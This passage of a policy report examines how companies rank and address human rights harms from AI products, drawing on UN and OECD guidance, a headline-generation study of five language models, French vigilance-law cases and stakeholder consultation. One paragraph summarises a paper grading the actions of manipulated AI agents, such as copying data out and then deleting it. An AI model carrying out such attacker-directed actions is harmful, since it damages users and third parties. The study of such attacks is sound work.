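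A severity threshold could also remove lost trust from the list altogether. A single fake news picture does little to the person who sees it, so an assessor who applied the threshold to each picture would dismiss them all without considering how many there were. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same problem with social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the posts together do serious damage. The assessor should therefore look at the combined effect of a year's worth of pictures on the public. Surveys could track whether people still believe genuine photographs, but they could hardly separate one company's contribution from that of its competitors. Even so, lost trust is now on the list, whereas its value in the register was zero.

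### Testing a model against the criteria

Researchers have also used the criteria to test what a model produces. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, propose three stages:

1. Choose a real use of the model, and the tasks within it that could affect people's rights.
2. Design metrics for the scale, scope and likelihood of the harm.
3. Interpret the results for each right, this time including whether the harm could be put right.

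The metrics leave out irremediability because it depends on the organisation using the model. Careful editors at a newspaper can catch a bad headline that a website without editors would publish.

Their test case was news coverage of Donald Trump's false claim, made in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers had five models write headlines for 14 articles from outlets across the political spectrum, using 12 versions of the instruction. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and LLaMA 4 Maverick. The researchers also tried Grok but dropped it because its headlines were rarely coherent.

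| Right | Criterion | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Scale and likelihood | Whether the headline corrects the false claim | 53.3% did so explicitly, 28.2% implicitly, 18.5% not at all |
| Access to information | Scope | Uncorrected headlines that mention ethnicity | From 51.9% (GPT-4o) to 72.8% (Claude) |
| Freedom of thought | Scale and likelihood | Whether the headline changes the original's political slant | 3.0% strengthened it, 0.2% reversed it |
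| Freedom of thought | Scope | Change in references to the group | All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines |

Claude failed to correct the claim in only 13.8% of its headlines, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 24.8% for LLaMA. When it did fail, Claude was the most likely to name the Haitians, which the researchers count as a wider scope of harm. But Claude still produced fewer headlines than LLaMA that could hurt Haitians by naming them and leaving the claim uncorrected. Multiplying Claude's failure rate by the share of those failures that named the group gives about 10% of all its headlines. For LLaMA the share must have been about 13% or more, since no model named the group less often than GPT-4o.

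Some of the smaller differences between models may come from the labelling. The researchers sorted the headlines by keyword, which matched human labels 79% of the time. The uncorrected group is also mixed, as one of its examples is about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population and does not mention pets.

The final ratings depend on judgement. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although few headlines changed the political slant. Another assessor could have rated it low on the same data. The researchers write that metrics alone do not establish a human rights risk, and warn that their measures may not transfer to medicine or law.

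All five models are now old, so the study's method is more interesting than its scores. The study deals with a harm much like lost trust in photographs, and it shows how much a company could learn about such a harm. The image service could count how often it produces convincing news pictures without a label. That would measure the likelihood of the harm but not the pictures' effect on the people who see them, just as the study measured headlines and not readers' beliefs.

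### Other severity scores for AI

Newer scales use similar words for different things. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) take when an attacker manipulates them. The grade depends on whether the action can be reversed, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone lasting access. The top grade goes to a chain of increasingly severe actions, such as copying data out and then deleting it. Scope here means whether the action affects anyone besides the user, so an email to one stranger and an email to a million would count the same.

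In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges rate imagined AI harms from 1 to 5 for severity, magnitude and plausibility. A magnitude of 5 means that the harm could affect most of society, so the harm to the 2,000 people in the fakes would score close to 1. Severity is rated separately, so the low magnitude score at least doesn't reduce it. But the judges don't explain their ratings, so an affected person would have no reasoning to dispute.

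*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessments under the Digital Services Act, adds the duration of the harm. It also scores the effect on people's well-being separately from their financial loss, and assesses whether each can be reversed. Daisy Dixon might have lost no money, so a scale based on financial loss would have missed what Grok's users did to her.

Practitioners have not settled on any of these methods. A privacy professional interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) said "there is no accepted methodology" for fundamental rights assessments and was waiting for guidelines from the authorities.

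### Can there be a risk to a right?

Lawyers usually ask whether someone has violated a right, and the answer is yes or no. Risk assessors ask how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The EU's proposal for data protection impact assessments combined the two approaches by requiring organisations to assess "risks to the rights and freedoms" of people.

Niels van Dijk, Raphaël Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit questioned the combination of risk and rights in *A risk to a right?* (2016). They warned that merging the two could change the meaning of both in ways that were hard to predict, and that the assessments might themselves endanger the rights to privacy and data protection. In an earlier conference paper, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) argued that the outcome would depend on who was allowed to define what the assessment covers and how.

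Suppose the tool that sorts job applications penalises career gaps, some of them due to disability, and the law counts this as discrimination. A lawyer would tell the developer to stop, but an assessor who recorded it as a moderate risk to the right to non-discrimination might schedule the fix for next year. The assessment would still list the right, but only as one of many items to manage.

The three scholars did not rule out combining the concepts, and they suggested learning from courts and environmental regulation, which relate risks to rights in other ways. Gellert later interpreted a risk to a right as the risk of breaking data protection principles. That risk is easier to assess, but focusing on it shifts attention from the person to the rules, as La Poste's "risk of non-compliance" did.

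Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, argue that interferences with a right range from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and that an assessor can measure where a case falls on this spectrum. They complain that existing methods rely on vague or circular terms such as "gravity", which the UN uses to define scale. La Poste's new scale avoids such terms for injuries by counting days off work, but nobody has an equally concrete measure for being digitally undressed.

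Courts sometimes value such harms in money. An EU court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data outside the EU. But when preparing the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms without giving them a unit, as courts do when they decide which of two rights weighs more in a particular case. Such a ranking is enough to put the fakes above the faulty output. It does not justify adding up scores, because a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The totals of 8, 10 and 11 for the image service should therefore not be given much weight.

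Ranking harms only determines which particular harm to deal with first, and does not mean trading them off. The UN recognises no hierarchy among rights, so privacy as such does not come before non-discrimination. *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025), from the responsible-business consultancy BSR, also rules out offsetting risks to human rights against benefits, so the image service could not excuse the fakes by pointing to the millions of people who enjoy its other pictures.

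The AI Act is less strict on this point. It bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, which Gasiola and colleagues take as a sign that a good enough purpose can outweigh a severe harm. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise puts a balancing test after the assessment of likelihood and severity. A company that weighs harms this way should record their severity before it considers the benefits, so readers can see what harm it was willing to accept.

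### The worst-off person

A total can hide how unevenly a harm is spread. The fakes would cost 2,000 people €40 million, or €20,000 each on average. The total would be the same if 1,980 of them lost €10,000 each and the other 20 lost just over €1 million each, because they had to give up their careers or could no longer live safely at home. Those 20 people need different help, and perhaps different safeguards, but a register that lists only the total would not show them.

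The UN's criteria offer some protection here because a harm's scale, meaning how grave it is, can be enough to make it severe. An assessor can therefore list what happened to the 20 as a separate harm and rank it by its gravity. The UN also tells companies to consider whether groups such as children or minorities would suffer more from the same harm or from a delay in responding to it. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that Grok made pictures of her without her hijab, and the injury to her may be greater than a stranger scoring the pictures would guess.

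Ranking harms only by the worst case would place a fault that ruins one life level with a fault that ruins a thousand. The UN has no formula for weighing scale (how grave a harm is) against scope (how many people it affects), but a company can at least report the two figures separately.

### Who assigns the scores

A company usually scores its own harms and decides which risks are acceptable. This may lead to what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A company could collect little data and then report that it had observed no harm, which makes the risk zero under one common interpretation of probability. It could also choose the lowest plausible estimate.

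One recommendation is to require estimates under several interpretations. An image service, for example, would then have to report the chance of a sexualised fake per picture, per year and per person shown. The OECD's voluntary guidance encourages companies to publish their criteria and reasons and to involve stakeholders in setting priorities.

Severity scores are somewhat harder to skew than scores for cost to the company. Outsiders can often check how many people a harm affected and whether harmful pictures are still online, but they can rarely check a company's private forecast of its legal bills. Scale, meaning how serious the harm is, is the easiest part of a severity score to skew because it requires a judgement about what the harm means to someone else.

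### The harms further down the list

Under the UN guide, a ranking only determines the order in which a company deals with harms. The company remains accountable for every harm on the list, so it may not use the ranking as an excuse to deal with the first few and forget the rest. The guide also warns that a mild harm can become serious if nobody deals with it.

A company that keeps launching products will keep finding new severe harms and may never address the less severe ones. The OECD describes due diligence as a process that companies should improve over time and aren't expected to perfect. This is realistic, but it could let companies postpone work on lesser harms indefinitely. The OECD does expect them to show progress against "outcome-oriented and time-bound targets".

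Such targets matter most for harms that nobody else will press the company to fix. At the image service, faulty output ranks last by severity, but customers with contracts will demand a repair anyway. If the assessor gives lost trust a low score for scale, it won't rank high, and no customer will demand that the company address it. A published deadline may then be the only way to tell that the company never did.

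## Consulting the people affected

To score a harm's severity, a company has to judge what it means to someone else. The developer of the application-sorting tool might rate a wrongful rejection as mild, since the applicant can apply elsewhere. An applicant who must find work by the end of the month to keep a residence permit would rate it as much more severe. The developer will probably learn this only by asking.

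Consultation can also supply facts. After talks with unions and other stakeholders, La Poste added hazardous substances in damaged parcels to its list of risks. Rejected applicants might tell the developer that employers' online forms leave no room to explain a career gap. The developer's engineers would miss this if they tested only the tool.

People outside the company can also notice harms that its list leaves out. The staff who write the list have reasons to overlook a harm that would be expensive to fix, and they are unlikely to ask whether software should sort applications at all.

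### What the UN and the OECD expect

Principle 18 of the United Nations Guiding Principles says that a company assessing its impacts should carry out "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders". How much consultation is appropriate depends on the company's size and on the nature and context of its operations. The company should consult people directly and allow for language and other barriers. If direct consultation is impossible, it can use reasonable alternatives, such as consulting independent experts, human rights defenders and other civil society groups. Principle 20 adds that a company should draw on feedback from affected people when it checks whether its measures work.

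The UN text doesn't define "meaningful", but the OECD's AI guidance defines it as engagement that is two-way, in good faith and responsive to people's views. The company should give people timely, truthful and complete information, and let them comment before making major decisions that may affect them. They can help decide what a product is for, design it, choose its data, test it and monitor it after release. The people concerned include those whose data trained the system, the workers who labelled that data, and communities affected by the computing.

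The OECD also makes a concession to very large companies, which may have hundreds of AI systems and be unable to consult people at every stage of each one. These companies can hold more general discussions and apply the lessons to individual products. Consultation on a specific product "may only be practical for certain high-risk contexts". This is realistic, but a general discussion about AI in recruitment is unlikely to reveal that one particular tool marks down career gaps. The sorting tool should at least qualify for specific consultation, because the OECD lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. It does not list image generation, so the company behind the image service could more easily argue that a general discussion was enough.

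### What La Poste had to prove

Under French law, companies are meant to draw up the vigilance plan "in association" with their stakeholders, but they must establish the alert mechanism "in consultation" with representative trade unions. The French word translated here as "consultation", *concertation*, implies working something out together.

La Poste argued that it had done this. It had run an alert channel for its own employees since 2011 and one for the workers of suppliers and subcontractors since 2019, and it had presented them to the unions at meetings of its social dialogue committee. It produced invitations and slides as evidence, but had no minutes of the meetings. Two slides from the July 2019 meeting dealt with the alert mechanism, and the February 2021 material showed diagrams of channels that were already open.

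The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris held that a company cannot satisfy this duty merely by collecting opinions on a finished mechanism. The Cour d'appel de Paris agreed. *Concertation* "differs from a simple consultation on a predefined project", as the law firm Gide translates it in *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance”*. The company must share information and exchange views and proposals with the unions before it designs the mechanism, and must be able to prove that it did. La Poste objected that nobody had asked for minutes and that the law did not require them. The appeal court replied that La Poste still had to show that a discussion took place, and noted that the union SUD PTT had expressly asked for a discussion in July 2020.

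Neither court gave the unions a veto. The lower court asked whether La Poste had tried to build the mechanism with them, which it could have done without reaching an agreement. But an AI developer that showed a panel of users a finished complaints page and asked for their comments would fail this test.

La Poste also pointed out that SUD PTT had raised no substantive questions when the company presented its risk map in February 2021. The lower court considered this irrelevant. Stakeholders who say nothing while a company drafts its plan can still serve the company with formal notice later, and the court regarded such a notice as part of improving the plan out of court. Otherwise a company could protect itself by holding a meeting at which people had too little information to object.

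### No duty to consult on the risk map

The lower court had described risk mapping as something a company does "in consultation with stakeholders". On appeal, La Poste complained that this added a condition to the law. SUD PTT replied that the court had not faulted the map on that ground. The Cour d'appel de Paris held that the law encourages dialogue but does not require a company to consult when it maps its risks, and that the lower court had not required this either. The lower court's order did not depend on consultation, but its description of mapping sounded like a requirement. La Poste said in its press release that the appeal court had substantially corrected the lower court's interpretation of the duty of vigilance, and on this point the company did get a useful clarification.

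The rest of the plan depends on the map. Unions must have a say in how people report harm, but the company can decide alone which harms to look for, which suppliers to check for them and what to do first. Someone can still report a harm missing from the map, but often only after it has hurt somebody. The UN expects companies to consult when they identify harms, but on the appeal court's reading, nobody can use the French law to enforce that part of Principle 18.

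La Poste's map omitted illegal work even though the union SUD PTT knew about the strikes by undocumented workers. Consulting the unions earlier might have helped. But if La Poste's account is right, the union stayed silent in 2021, which suggests that showing people a finished map does little to draw out what they know. Asking them which harms they see before showing them the company's list would probably work better.

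The firm duty is also limited to the unions that represent La Poste's own workforce. Applied to the sorting tool, it would give the developer's employees, but not the rejected applicants, a say in the alert mechanism.

### Who gets consulted about AI

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared AI guidance on consultation with what companies do. In 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, they found five expected benefits of consultation: shifting decision-making power, understanding the setting in which people will use a system, anticipating risks, building understanding and trust, and enabling public scrutiny. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making the product more valuable to customers or complying with the law.

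The sample is not representative, since 99 of the 130 came from a paid research platform and the interviewees volunteered. Still, the result fits the way companies usually develop software. In one popular approach, developers work closely with customers, and in another, they test designs on users. With neither approach do they seek out people who are harmed without being customers or users. The developer of the sorting tool could talk to employers every week and never hear about the wrongful rejections, because employers don't see them either. Consulting only customers and users can even make the ranking of harms worse, because it gives the company more detail about the problems it would have to pay for anyway.

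Academic projects don't necessarily do better. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software that people outside the development team helped create. In most of the projects, those people could not influence the core objectives.

Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects from around the world. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. By contrast, *Co-Producing AI* (2025) found that projects often consult people during a single phase and leave experts to define the problem, deploy the system and oversee it afterwards. The findings may differ because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and excluded those that merely tested a product on users. He also searched mainly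 in English and German.

Even in this favourable selection, it is hard to tell what participation achieved. Mushkani recorded who took part, how and at what stage for every project, but the evidence varied in quality and often lacked independent confirmation. One encouraging case is WeBuildAI, a 2019 project that *Co-Producing AI* cites as an example of how repeated rounds of engagement can shape a system. But nobody has shown that AI companies which consult affected people go on to cause less harm than those which don't.

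### People who speak for others

In many projects, somebody else speaks for the people affected:

| Project | Who took part | Whom the system affects |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County's child welfare tool | Professional intermediaries | Families reported for suspected maltreatment |
| A city's public register of algorithms | City staff, the city's ombudsman and civil society groups | Residents |
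| Fairness workshops at the lending platform Kiva | Nine Kiva employees | Borrowers, lenders and lending partners |

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool that scores a family's risk when someone calls the child welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment. The county commissioned an external ethical review and evaluations of the process and its impact, and presented all this as a model of responsible governance. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official documents and found that professionals had participated in place of the families, who appeared only as subjects of data. Objections to scoring families at all were no longer being considered by the time participation began.

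The official documents also never mentioned the findings of a 2019 study with affected families, even to reject them. The study came too late for the original design, but the county could have considered it afterwards. The county's documents also may not include every objection.

The register study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), chose participants for their expertise in governing algorithms and their understanding of how algorithms affect citizens. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) chose Kiva employees who knew about fairness problems facing borrowers, lenders or lending partners. Both choices suited the studies' purposes, since one concerned the register and the other sought measures that Kiva would find useful. But some of the Kiva employees were not close to the people whose interests were at stake.

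An employee who deals with lending partners can often supply facts about borrowers, and may know, for example, that those in one region keep failing an identity check. But the employee can't say how much a refused loan matters to a borrower who needed it to buy seed before the planting season. The employee also can't accept a risk on the borrower's behalf, because no borrower has authorised this.

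A union has a mandate from its members, but it may not protect other workers it campaigns for. SUD PTT also campaigned for subcontracted workers, but its demand that La Poste drop firms using undeclared labour might not have protected those workers. A company could therefore record whether each person it consults would suffer the harm, has authority from those who would, or only knows about them. Readers could then see whether a severity score came only from people who would never suffer the harm.

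### Asking people to imagine harms

Several research teams have developed methods for people without technical training. In *Particip-AI* (2024), participants imagine a use of AI and describe its benefits, the harm if someone misuses it, the harm if it fails, and what would happen if nobody built it. They name the groups most affected and rate the size of the impact on an eight-point scale. Their answers about not building the system record objections to its purpose, which the Allegheny process failed to do, and show what people would lose by giving up a useful system.

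Other methods use stories about how a technology changes a character's life. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) uses such stories to help officials and legislators see which harms a policy needs to address. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) also works with laypeople, because their knowledge of their own circumstances can fill gaps in expert assessments. For example, someone who has cared for a sick parent might write a story about a carer who gets no replies to job applications.

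A story can give engineers something to test, even though the imagined harm may never happen and people may mostly repeat what they have read in the news. After reading the story about the carer, for example, the developer could run the same applications through the sorting tool with and without a two-year gap and compare the scores.

### European rules on asking people

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing AI, has a separate stage for engaging stakeholders. Assessors work out who may be affected, consider how their background could limit what they notice, set goals for the engagement and choose a method. HUDERIA therefore includes consultation where French law makes it optional.

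Article 35(9) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that carries out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". It need not do so if this would harm commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. In guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities suggested surveys or questions to staff representatives. They also said that an organisation should record its reasons if it goes against the views it receives or decides not to ask.

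Organisations seem to use this provision rarely. The organisation decides whether consultation is appropriate, and it can usually find a commercial interest that consultation might harm. Since most of these assessments stay internal, the people it didn't consult are unlikely to find out. The duty also covers only people whose data the organisation uses, so it would not help anyone who loses trust in news photographs because of somebody else's fake.

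### People who are hard to find

Rejected applicants may not know that software scored them. The AI Act is due to require employers to tell them from December 2027, but the developer could start earlier by having employers send an invitation to the consultation with each rejection. The invitation has to go to everyone rejected because the developer doesn't yet know which rejections were wrong.

Choosing people at random from a wider group would work less well. The tool wrongly rejects 600 of the 10,000 qualified applicants with career gaps, or 6%. If 12 of those 10,000 applicants were chosen at random, the chance that none of them had suffered the harm would be about 48% (0.94 to the power of 12). Inviting rejected applicants avoids this problem, although the angriest may be the most likely to reply. The replies could reveal what harms exist, but not how common they are.

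The 2,000 people in the image service's sexualised fakes are even harder to find, because nobody knows before the launch who they will be. The company could instead consult people already targeted by users of similar services, and organisations that support them. They could explain how quickly the pictures spread and which reporting procedures failed. The company should pay them for this and let them decide how much to disclose, since talking about the pictures may be painful.

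Lost trust in news photographs affects the whole public, so there is no particular group to invite. A random sample of the public could supply the missing score for the scale of this harm by answering a question like the one in *Particip-AI*. But people would be judging a loss they had only imagined, and the average could hide large differences. If nobody believed a photojournalist's genuine pictures of a massacre, the photojournalist would lose far more than someone who rarely follows the news. The company should question the people with the most to lose separately and report their answers alongside the average.

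### Consultation that changes nothing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a project look good without giving participants real influence. Mushkani describes a related criticism, that participation can become "validation theater" when communities supply data or legitimacy but get little say or benefit. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meaningful rights-holders engagement is key for human rights impact assessments*, companies' due diligence beyond AI also still excludes affected communities in practice, despite Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

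Consultation that changes nothing can still be worth money to a company. The OECD argues that people who take part come to understand the reasons for decisions, which creates "procedural trust even when they might not agree with every choice". If that trust led participants to complain less, or a court took the meetings as a sign of care, the pass-through rate would fall even though the product and its harm stayed the same.

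A company can consider a suggestion and still reject it. For example, job applicants might ask for a recruiter to read every application, and the company might have good reasons to prefer retraining the tool. If it publishes its answer to each main objection, along with what it changed and when, outsiders can judge those reasons. Mushkani treats public responses to feedback as one sign that a project has real oversight. Publishing responses would also have helped La Poste, which could not show what its unions had said or how it had replied.

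People who work irregular hours or care for relatives often can't afford to spend an unpaid afternoon in a workshop, and they may be the ones a system harms most. Paying participants can help them attend. The Kiva researchers paid their participants $20, even though these were employees of the organisation. But members of a paid panel may hold back criticism if they want the company to invite them again. An independent body could choose the members and pay them for a fixed term, with the company covering the cost.

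Neither payment nor published answers help someone who discovers a harm after the consultation has ended. That person would need a right to demand a new assessment. The formal notice under the French vigilance law, which has a three-month deadline, comes close to such a right. Data protection law requires organisations to review an assessment when the risk changes, but it doesn't let the people affected trigger the review.

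An AI developer could voluntarily offer something similar. It could agree to reassess the tool whenever someone presents evidence of a serious harm missing from its map, and to publish its answer within three months. Requiring evidence would keep the number of requests manageable, but a rejected applicant usually has only one rejection to show and cannot see how the tool scored anyone else. Unions, carers' groups or researchers could collect many such cases if the developer let them test the tool.

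## Harm done through customers and users

Employers rely on the sorting tool's scores to reject applicants, and users ask the image service for sexualised fakes. Companies that provide such products can truthfully say that somebody else did the harm. Under the UN and OECD texts, this changes what the companies have to do, but they usually still have to do something.

### Three kinds of involvement

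The OECD expects a company to work out how it is involved in each harm it identifies. Customers and users count as business relationships for this purpose, as suppliers do.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities do the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy it |
| Contributing | Its activities do the harm in combination with someone else's, or lead, help or encourage someone else to do it | Stop or prevent its own part, remedy that part, and use leverage to reduce the rest |
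| Directly linked | Another party does the harm, and a business relationship ties it to the company's products, services or operations | Use leverage, and build more if it has too little |

A contribution has to be substantial to count. A company that is only directly linked to a harm has no duty to provide a remedy itself, which gives companies a reason to describe their involvement that way.

The OECD illustrates the differences with invented companies. Company V, which develops a generative model, causes harm to its users' privacy by training the model on their private data without properly telling them and failing to stop it from leaking that data.

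In an OECD example, Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and chat messages, and can flag those who often criticise their employer. Company A, which has been fined for union busting, installs the software in a warehouse and uses the results to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. X contributes to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to be harmful, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and A was a risky customer. In a variation, an academic institution gets the same software to study productivity but also monitors its own staff without their informed consent. The OECD finds that X did not contribute substantially to this harm, because the stated purpose was not likely to cause harm and nothing marked the institution as a risky customer.

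That is generous to X. The warehouse's software and the institution's lacked the same safeguards, and a version that hid workers' names would have protected both groups. A seller could even conclude that it is safer to ask customers few questions. The OECD partly guards against this by suggesting that companies set criteria for flagging high-risk sales, investigate those sales before approving them, and reward sales staff partly for responsible conduct.

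In the last example, Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys labelled images from Company B. B's workers say that viewing graphic pictures has damaged their mental health, and B offers them no support. Y is directly linked to this harm, and may begin contributing to it if it keeps buying from B and does nothing about the problem.

By the same reasoning, the developer of the sorting tool contributes to the wrongful rejections, because employers use the tool as intended and the fault lies in its scores. Whether the image service contributes depends largely on its safeguards. It does if its filters are weak and the fakes were foreseeable, but it may be only directly linked to the harm if one determined user gets past good filters.

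### Using leverage and ending a relationship

A company has the most leverage over a customer before the sale, when it can refuse the contract or attach conditions. Afterwards it can still withhold updates, customer support or access to its servers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps much of its leverage, while one that lets people download the model gives most of it up. The OECD notes that licence terms may be hard to enforce for fully downloadable systems.

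The OECD suggests preventing misuse by turning away certain users, limiting how many outputs a system can produce per hour, removing some capabilities, prohibiting some uses, or suspending the system. The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers, so it can start with the broad areas where harm is most significant.

Small customers have little leverage over a large developer, but they can act together through an industry association, as far as competition law allows. They can also concentrate on "control points", the few companies that many others depend on, such as chipmakers and developers of foundation models.

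As a last resort, a company may consider ending the relationship when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when it believes they cannot work, or when the harm is severe enough. The OECD often prefers that the company stay if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. Before leaving, the company should consider whom its departure would hurt. If Company Y dropped Company B, the workers who label images might lose their jobs without getting any treatment. This concern matters much less with a user who keeps making sexualised fakes, since closing the account harms nobody else.

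The OECD also lets a company consider how crucial the relationship is to its business. This brings the company's own interests back into a decision about harm to others, so a developer might keep an abusive customer because the contract is valuable. A company that cannot leave should keep monitoring the relationship and reconsider staying when circumstances change. The OECD suggests the company may also want to explain its decision publicly.

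### Customers' emissions in the TotalEnergies judgment

The French vigilance law covers harm resulting from the activities of a company, its subsidiaries, and its suppliers and subcontractors, but doesn't mention customers. TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas group, relied on this omission when four associations and the City of Paris sued it over climate change. On 25 June 2026 the Paris court that had ruled against La Poste in 2023 decided partly in the claimants' favour.

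The dispute was mainly about Scope 3 emissions. In standard carbon accounting, Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers those from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sells. For 2024, TotalEnergies reported 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide under Scopes 1 and 2, and 342 million under Scope 3. Its risk map covered only Scopes 1 and 2, so it left out about nine-tenths of the total.

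In its *Judgment* (2026), the Paris Court of Justice first decided that the law covers climate change. It held that "environment" includes the climate because Parliament had based the law on the UN and OECD principles and wanted it to apply broadly. A company has to answer only for serious risks to which its own activities contribute, not for all the warming since the Industrial Revolution.

The court then turned to the word "resulting". It did not add customers to the list in the law. Instead, it asked whether the emissions from burning the fuel are a consequence of what TotalEnergies itself does, and gave two reasons for thinking so:

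- **Causation:** extracting, refining and selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to someone burning it, and the effect on the climate is the same wherever and whenever that happens. The court cited a 2024 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court reasoned that if nobody extracts the oil, nobody can burn it.
- **Influence:** TotalEnergies acknowledged that it can affect its customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells.

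TotalEnergies had also been reporting its Scope 3 emissions since 2016, so it could easily measure them. The court concluded that these emissions result from the group's own activities and that a plan that left them out was incomplete.

### What TotalEnergies has to do now

The company must add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures to address them, within six months of being served with the judgment. The court did not grant the claimants' requests for emissions targets, a halt to new oil and gas projects, and a daily penalty of 0.01% of annual turnover for any delay. As in La Poste's case, it held that a judge can require a company to adopt suitable measures but cannot choose them. It will still review whether the measures are reasonable, concrete and consistent with the map.

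According to the court's press release, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), the case returns to a judge on 21 January 2027. The court has postponed a separate claim about preventing ecological damage until it knows what TotalEnergies will do.

On the day of the judgment, TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to restrict its oil and gas projects and said it would add material from its sustainability report to the plan. It announced an appeal on 27 July. The company argues, as does the public prosecutor, that the law does not cover climate change. It also argues that it does not decide whether a motorist drives a petrol or an electric car. It warns that the court's reasoning would also make defence, aeronautics and car companies control how customers use their products, and notes that the EU's due diligence directive does not cover customers' activities.

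The appeal does not suspend the order, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The six months run from service of the judgment, so the deadline cannot fall before 25 December 2026. Debevoise also notes that the court said EU countries may keep stricter national rules, so the French law could reach further than the directive even if TotalEnergies is right about it.

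### Would the reasoning cover an AI model?

No court has applied this judgment to AI, so the comparison is an inference. Two commentaries read the ruling broadly, though neither extends it to AI. Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026) describes a duty that covers risks "economically and causally linked to the company's business model", even when third parties produce the emissions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that the ruling could apply to any company whose customers generate significant emissions with its products.

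Harm by users can also result from an AI company's product and business model. If the image service charges for altering photographs of real people and does little to filter the requests, users make the fakes with a feature it sells. The service also has more influence over its users than TotalEnergies has over motorists, because it can refuse a request before any harm occurs. If motorists' freedom to choose another car did not excuse TotalEnergies, users' freedom to make a different request seems a weak excuse for a company that answers every request itself.

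The causal link is weaker for an image service, however, because most of its users never make a sexualised fake, whereas practically all fuel is burnt. A company with many users can still foresee that a tiny share of harmful requests will add up to many fakes a year. It is also better able to prevent the harm than an oil company is, because it could block the fakes and go on selling other pictures, whereas nobody can burn petrol without releasing carbon dioxide. The court did not need to decide whether greater influence can make up for a weaker causal link, because it found that TotalEnergies had both influence over the harm and a causal link to it.

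| Product | Does ordinary use do the harm? | What the company can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes, whenever someone burns it | Its investments and the energy it sells |
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs | Yes, unless the person consented | Every request, and whether to sell the app at all |
| A general image service | Only some of the time | Every request |
| A downloadable image model | Only some of the time | Mostly the design, before release |

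The argument is strongest for the undressing app, where the harm is what customers pay for, and weakest for the downloadable model. A court might also find that a user who deliberately breaks the law interrupts the causal link. This problem did not arise with motorists, who burn petrol lawfully.

Even if the reasoning carried over, it would bind few AI developers, because the French law covers only very large companies headquartered in France. The law could still affect some foreign developers indirectly. If a large French retailer bought the sorting tool from an American company under a long-term contract, the wrongful rejections would arguably result from the retailer's own recruitment, and the developer would be one of its suppliers. The retailer would then have to examine both its recruitment and the developer.

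### IDEMIA and Kenya's digital identity system

IDEMIA, a French company that makes technology for identifying people by their fingerprints, faces and other physical features, has already faced a claim under the law over a customer's use of its products. In 2018 it agreed to supply the Kenyan government with equipment for a new digital identity system, which was meant to give each person enrolled a unique number.

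Kenya's Nubian and Somali communities have long had difficulty obtaining the documents they would need to register for an identity number. Without a number, people would be unable to use many government services or make purchases, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya*. In 2020 a Kenyan court ordered the government to establish a sound legal framework before operating the identity system, but IDEMIA had already signed its contract by then.

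Two Kenyan groups, the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the Nubian Rights Forum, and the European organisation Data Rights began serving formal notices on IDEMIA in 2021. They sued in Paris on 29 July 2022. The Kenya Human Rights Commission said IDEMIA had not carried out human rights due diligence on the contract. IDEMIA insisted it had supplied only devices for registering people and had not developed the system's software.

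In the OECD's terms, the government would cause the exclusion. IDEMIA's involvement would depend on how much its equipment helped and how clearly the company could have foreseen the danger. As in the claim against Company X, the customer planned to use the product for its intended purpose. The claim is therefore a better parallel with TotalEnergies than most misuse of AI is, although registering people does not inevitably exclude anyone.

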